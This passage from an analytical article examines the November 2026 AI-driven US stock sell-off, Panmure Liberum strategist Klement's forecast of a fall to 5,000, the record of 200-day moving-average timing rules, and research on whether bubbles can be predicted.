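| 20 November | 6,910.39 | −3.7% | 11.6% |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | +1.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 December | 7,405.98 | | 5.3% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | −1.5% | 6.7% |

On 17 November, the S&P 500 closed below its 200-day average for the first time since April, according to 东方财富网's *标普500指数快速跌破关键均线后 技术派关注哪些止跌信号？* (2026). AI chip stocks contributed little to that day's fall. Nvidia slipped only 0.4%, although it had lost 17% since the start of the previous week. Financial companies and utilities fell most, and software shares did badly, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Traders were also growing more confident that the Federal Reserve would raise interest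 rates in December.

Nvidia published its quarterly results that evening, which were far better than analysts had expected. Two days later, Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. The market fell anyway, with more than 90% of S&P 500 companies losing value on 19 November as investors worried that the AI boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). Nvidia's shares dropped 13.8% on 20 November.

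This does not fit well with Klement's claim in October that investors would ignore every other problem as long as the story about AI profits held. Shares in the most important supplier of AI chips collapsed within three days of it reporting excellent profits. Klement could reply that investors care about future profits, which tighter export controls on chips had put in doubt. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes his claim less useful for timing a crash, because investors can lose faith in future profits at any time.

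The index rebounded just as abruptly, gaining 5.6% in the four trading days after the low, its best week in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). AI shares surged on Monday, then dragged the market down again on Tuesday (Choe, 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*).

By 30 November the S&P 500 had climbed back to its 200-day average, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Bounce Tests 200-Day Average After Semiconductor, AI Selloff* (2026). At midday it was probably still just below the average, at about 7,300, down 3.7% for the month. On 17 November the index closed at 7,340, below the average, so the average must have been higher than that. The average has probably risen slightly since, because the prices dropping out of it are from early in the year, when the index was mostly around 6,900.

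On those figures, the index probably closed above its average on 3 December and was below it again on 4 December. An investor who traded on every crossing may have bought back in early December and had to sell again within days.

Stocks fell on 4 December partly because OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly changed in two months, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia was also about to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report, a day after senators had questioned its chief executive about chips that ended up in China. But more shares in the index rose than fell that day, as the Associated Press reported in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), so the fall was much narrower than in November.

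American employers also cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November. This lowered the ten-year government bond yield from 5.08% to 5.02%. The yield is still just above the 5% level that Ruchir Sharma considers dangerous, though this may not yet be the decisive breach he warned of. Traders put the chance of a rate increase on 9 December at about 95%.

The S&P 500 would have to fall another 2,297 points, or 31.5%, from its 4 December close to reach Klement's target of 5,000 by the end of 2027. That close is the latest available as of Sunday 6 December, and the fall would average about 3% a month for almost 13 months. At its November low, the index had fallen only a third of the way, in points, from its record to the target. By 4 December, after a partial recovery, it was less than a fifth of the way there.

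A fall this large within about a year is rare. Since 1928, the S&P 500 and its predecessor have lost more than 30% in only three calendar years: 1931, 1937 and 2008. This record doesn't refute Klement, because he thinks conditions are unusual, but he needs strong evidence to raise the probability from about 3% to the more than 50% that a central forecast implies.

### The defensive note

Panmure Liberum said in a note that it was "adopting a fully defensive position". Young reported the note on 20 November, ten minutes before the New York market opened for its worst day of the sell-off. Klement had named his signal in advance, more specifically than many forecasters do, and he acted on it within three days.

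Whether investors who simply sold American shares were better off two weeks later depended on whether they sold on 17 or 19 November. The S&P 500 closed on 4 December 0.6% lower than on 17 November, when the signal came, but 1.7% higher than on 19 November, the last close before the note became public.

Managers of share funds can't move all their clients' money into cash, so after joking that the best positions were "cash and the foetal positions", Klement and Reis offered ten British shares to hold instead. In order of preference, they were:

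1. GSK, a drug company
2. AstraZeneca, a drug company
3. Unilever, which makes food and household goods
4. Experian, a credit-data company
5. Diageo, which makes spirits and beer
6. Sage, which sells accounting software
7. Haleon, which makes toothpaste and painkillers
8. Relx, which sells legal and scientific information
9. Reckitt Benckiser, which makes cleaning and health products
10. Croda, a chemicals company

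Most of the list follows the logic of Klement's October advice, although the tobacco companies he also recommended then are missing.

Experian, Sage and Relx are on the list for a different reason. Their shares fell earlier because investors feared that AI would replace their products, but Klement and Reis think those fears are exaggerated and expect the shares to recover once the AI bubble bursts. A recovery would make sense if the bubble burst because AI turned out to be less useful than investors had hoped. If it burst because the hyperscalers ran out of cheap money while the models kept improving, Sage's products would still have to compete with those models.

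Early evidence from American software companies in a similar position counts against the idea. Salesforce fell 9.5% and ServiceNow 6.5% on 17 November, according to Xinhua. Nvidia was already down 17% by then. One day proves little, but investors were evidently willing to sell AI's suppliers and the companies it was supposed to hurt in the same week.

According to Ehsan, a fund that holds every S&P 500 company in about equal amounts lost 6.8% between 11 and 20 November, compared with 9.2% for one that weights them by market value. The typical company fell almost three quarters as much as the index. Fund managers who move into defensive shares can expect to lose less than their rivals in a crash, but their clients would probably still lose money.

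### How well has the rule worked?

Meb Faber, an American fund manager, published the best-known test in *A Quantitative Approach to Tactical Asset Allocation* (2007). He checked the market once a month instead of every day. His hypothetical investor held shares when the S&P 500 ended the month above its average for the past ten months (about 200 trading days), and moved into short-term government debt when it ended below. Over more than a century of data, this strategy earned roughly one percentage point a year more than holding shares throughout, before taxes and trading costs. It also cut the worst drawdown from more than 80% to about 50%.

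The smaller drawdown is the more reliable of the two results. The 80% loss happened between 1929 and 1932, when shares fell for almost three years, so even an investor following a slow rule had plenty of time to sell. That one episode probably also accounts for a good part of the extra return. Faber's investor did worse than the market in roughly four years out of ten, which many people would find hard to tolerate.

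Later tests were less favourable on returns. In *Stocks for the Long Run*, the economist Jeremy Siegel tested a 200-day rule on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, from 1886. After trading costs, the rule earned less than holding the shares, though with less risk. In *The real-life performance of market timing with moving average and time-series momentum rules*, Valeriy Zakamulin (2014) argued that researchers who try many rules on the same history will find some that look good by luck. He therefore chose the rule using only data available at the time, then tested it on the years that followed, including realistic costs. At best it did only marginally better than holding shares.

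False alarms explain most of the disappointing results. The S&P 500 fell below its average on 10 March 2025, at 5,615, and dropped to 4,983 in April. An investor who sold at the signal avoided that drop but had to pay 4% more than the selling price to buy back in, because the index did not get back above its average for good until 12 May, at 5,844. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the spring of 2026, when the index spent time below its average before recovering in April. It then rose about 12% from its mid-April level to its October record, and anyone who turned defensive that spring and waited for the crash missed the whole gain.

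Andrew Thrasher, a portfolio manager at the American firm Financial Enhancement Group, found that the November break was the 22nd of its kind since 2005, 东方财富网 reported. The index was higher 10 trading days after such breaks in 62% of cases and 21 trading days after in 71%, which matches 13 and 15 of the 21 earlier breaks. The S&P 500 rises in nearly two thirds of all months. With so few cases, 71% can't be distinguished from that normal rate, so the signal is of almost no use for predicting the next month.

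The rule could still be useful despite Thrasher's count, because its benefit comes from a small number of very large falls. Suppose Klement is right and the index drops to 5,000. An investor sells at 7,340, waits until the index rises above its average again, and buys back at, say, 5,700. The same money now buys 29% more shares. If each false alarm costs 4%, as in 2025, that one success offsets about six of them. With roughly one signal a year, the rule breaks even if a crash on this scale happens about every seven years. Since 2005 there has been one clear case, in 2008, and a smaller opportunity in 2022.

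The rule is therefore worth much more to an investor who shares Klement's forecast. Someone who thinks a crash is likely in the next two years should be willing to bear the cost of a few false alarms, as they would pay for insurance. In his scenario, selling at the November signal would limit the loss to 6% from the record, compared with 36% if the investor held on through a fall to 5,000.

### Can anyone predict when a bubble will burst?

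Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, doubts that anyone can time a crash. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2014), he argued that a price rise counts as a bubble only if it makes a large fall predictable, and that nobody had reliably shown such falls to be predictable. People call a rise a bubble after prices have fallen, and they remember the forecaster who warned of it but forget the warnings about prices that kept rising.

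Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested his claim in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They found 40 cases since 1926 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, or 53%, the shares then crashed, meaning they fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

| Rise over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
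|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Fama was right about average returns. After an industry's shares had doubled, they did about as well as the market on average, because the industries that did not crash often kept rising steeply. For example, if 53 of 100 industries lose 40% and the other 47 gain 45%, an investor with equal amounts in each ends up with almost exactly the original sum. Selling every industry that looked like a bubble would therefore have avoided a lot of risk without earning any more.

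But the chance of a crash did rise with the size of the boom, as Fama's critics had argued. Greenwood and his colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when booms had certain features, such as volatile prices and companies selling a lot of new shares. Even so, the end of a boom was hard to time. In the 21 industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average after the boom met the test and before they peaked.

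The S&P 500 is far below the threshold. It rose 36% in the two years before its record, from about 5,750 in early October 2024. Some chip companies have risen far more, and the study would give reason to worry about them. It offers much less evidence about whether the whole index will lose a third of its value.

Sales of new shares are a warning sign that investors can check now. In January, Owen Lamont of Acadian thought AI was not yet a bubble. By November he put the chance that it was one at 70%, partly because companies and insiders were selling shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*. Klement suggested in the spring that enthusiasm would last until OpenAI and Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Anthropic has now done so, and the worst day of the sell-off came one day after its debut. That is a striking coincidence, but OpenAI has not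 yet sold shares to the public, and by Klement's reasoning it still has a motive to keep investors excited.

Alan Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" warning shows how expensive it can be to act too early. The S&P 500 was at 744 when he spoke on 5 December 1996, and it more than doubled to 1,527 by March 2000. At the bottom of the dot-com bust in October 2002, it was at 777, still higher than when he spoke. Someone who sold in 1996 and held short-term government debt would have earned enough interest to be slightly ahead by then, but that took almost six years, and a fund manager who did the same would probably have been fired long before.

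Following the moving average would have worked much better in that boom than acting on the warning. It would have kept an investor in shares for most of the rise, with some interruptions. It gave a lasting sell signal around the start of October 2000, when the index was only about 6% below its peak. This is a good argument for Klement's decision to wait for a signal instead of selling on his forecast.

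On 4 December 2026, an investor could compare the autumn's market to that of either 2007 or 1997, which had opposite outcomes. In 2007 the S&P 500 peaked on 9 October, lost 10% by 26 November and regained more than half of that loss in two weeks. By the end of 2008 it was 42% below its peak. In 1997 the index peaked on 7 October, lost 11% by 27 October and reached a new record in early December. The dot-com boom then continued for more than two years.

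Ehsan cites a similar list from Jared Blikre of Yahoo Finance. The index had fallen every day of a week, with four losses of 1% or more, in only five earlier years, including 1978 and 2008. Shares crashed in 2008 but not in 1978, and five cases are too few to estimate the odds of a crash.

Analysts who study price charts did no better at short-term forecasts. Mark Newton of Fundstrat expected the market to form a low on Friday 20 November, with 7,160 as the first level to watch. The market had its lowest close so far that day, but 250 points below that level. John Kolovos of Macro Risk Advisors was watching 7,000 and then 6,900. The close was within 11 points of 6,900, but analysts were discussing so many levels that one was bound to be close.

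### How good are the forecasters?

Year-end forecasts for the index have a poor record. In *Clueless About 2020, Wall Street Forecasters Are at It Again for 2021*, New York Times columnist Jeff Sommer (2020) compared Wall Street's median forecast with the actual result for each year since 2000. The forecast missed by about 13 percentage points a year on average, roughly twice the market's average yearly gain. It never predicted a down year, although the period included the dot-com bust and the financial crisis.

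The large banks agree that shares will rise in 2027, which is weak evidence against Klement because they predict a rise nearly every year. They are often right, but mainly because shares rise in most years.

Still, the banks' forecasts would have to be off by more than usual for the index to fall to Klement's target of 5,000. The eleven brokerages' average forecast of 8,591 implies a gain of 18% from the 4 December close, while 5,000 implies a loss of 31%, a difference of 49 percentage points. The banks missed by that much in 2008, the worst year in Sommer's comparison, when the median forecast was a rise of about 11% and the index fell 38%.

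Klement's record on this boom is too short to judge. He made two good calls. In the spring he thought a crash would probably not come in 2026, and on 4 December the index was still up almost 7% for the year. His October note appeared the day before the index set its record high, and it then fell 11.6% within seven weeks. But in mid-September he was still forecasting 8,300, so a client who followed his targets would have been optimistic until three weeks before the peak. 卞 nevertheless counts him among the first to predict the end of the current bull market.

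Banks have commercial reasons to be optimistic. They earn fees when companies such as Anthropic sell shares, and these sales are much easier in a rising market. Their strategists also have reason to make similar forecasts. If they all predict a gain and are wrong, no single strategist stands out, but one who predicts a crash that doesn't come may have to explain the mistake to clients who missed the gains.

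A small broker faces nearly the opposite incentive. If Klement had kept his target at 8,300, hardly anyone besides his clients would have noticed. His forecast of 5,000 got him coverage in China and a Reuters story that even appeared on a Houston radio station's website. He will be famous if he is right, while most people will forget the forecast if he is wrong. This doesn't mean he is insincere, but it means readers hear about extreme forecasts far more often than their accuracy warrants.

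Lamont also found, in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters* (2002), that economists made more radical forecasts as they grew older and better established, and that radical forecasts were generally less accurate. He studied forecasts of the economy, not of share prices, and average results don't show whether one particular forecast is right. But his findings are a reason to be a little more sceptical of a strategist with more than twenty years' experience whose target is 2,800 points below the lowest from any large bank.

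Panmure Liberum's advice to buy British shares for protection also suits its business. But the ten companies on its list are much larger than its typical client, so it probably has little to gain from recommending those ten. Unlike the October target, the advice will be easy to check. If the S&P 500 falls a long way, GSK, AstraZeneca and Unilever should fall much less.
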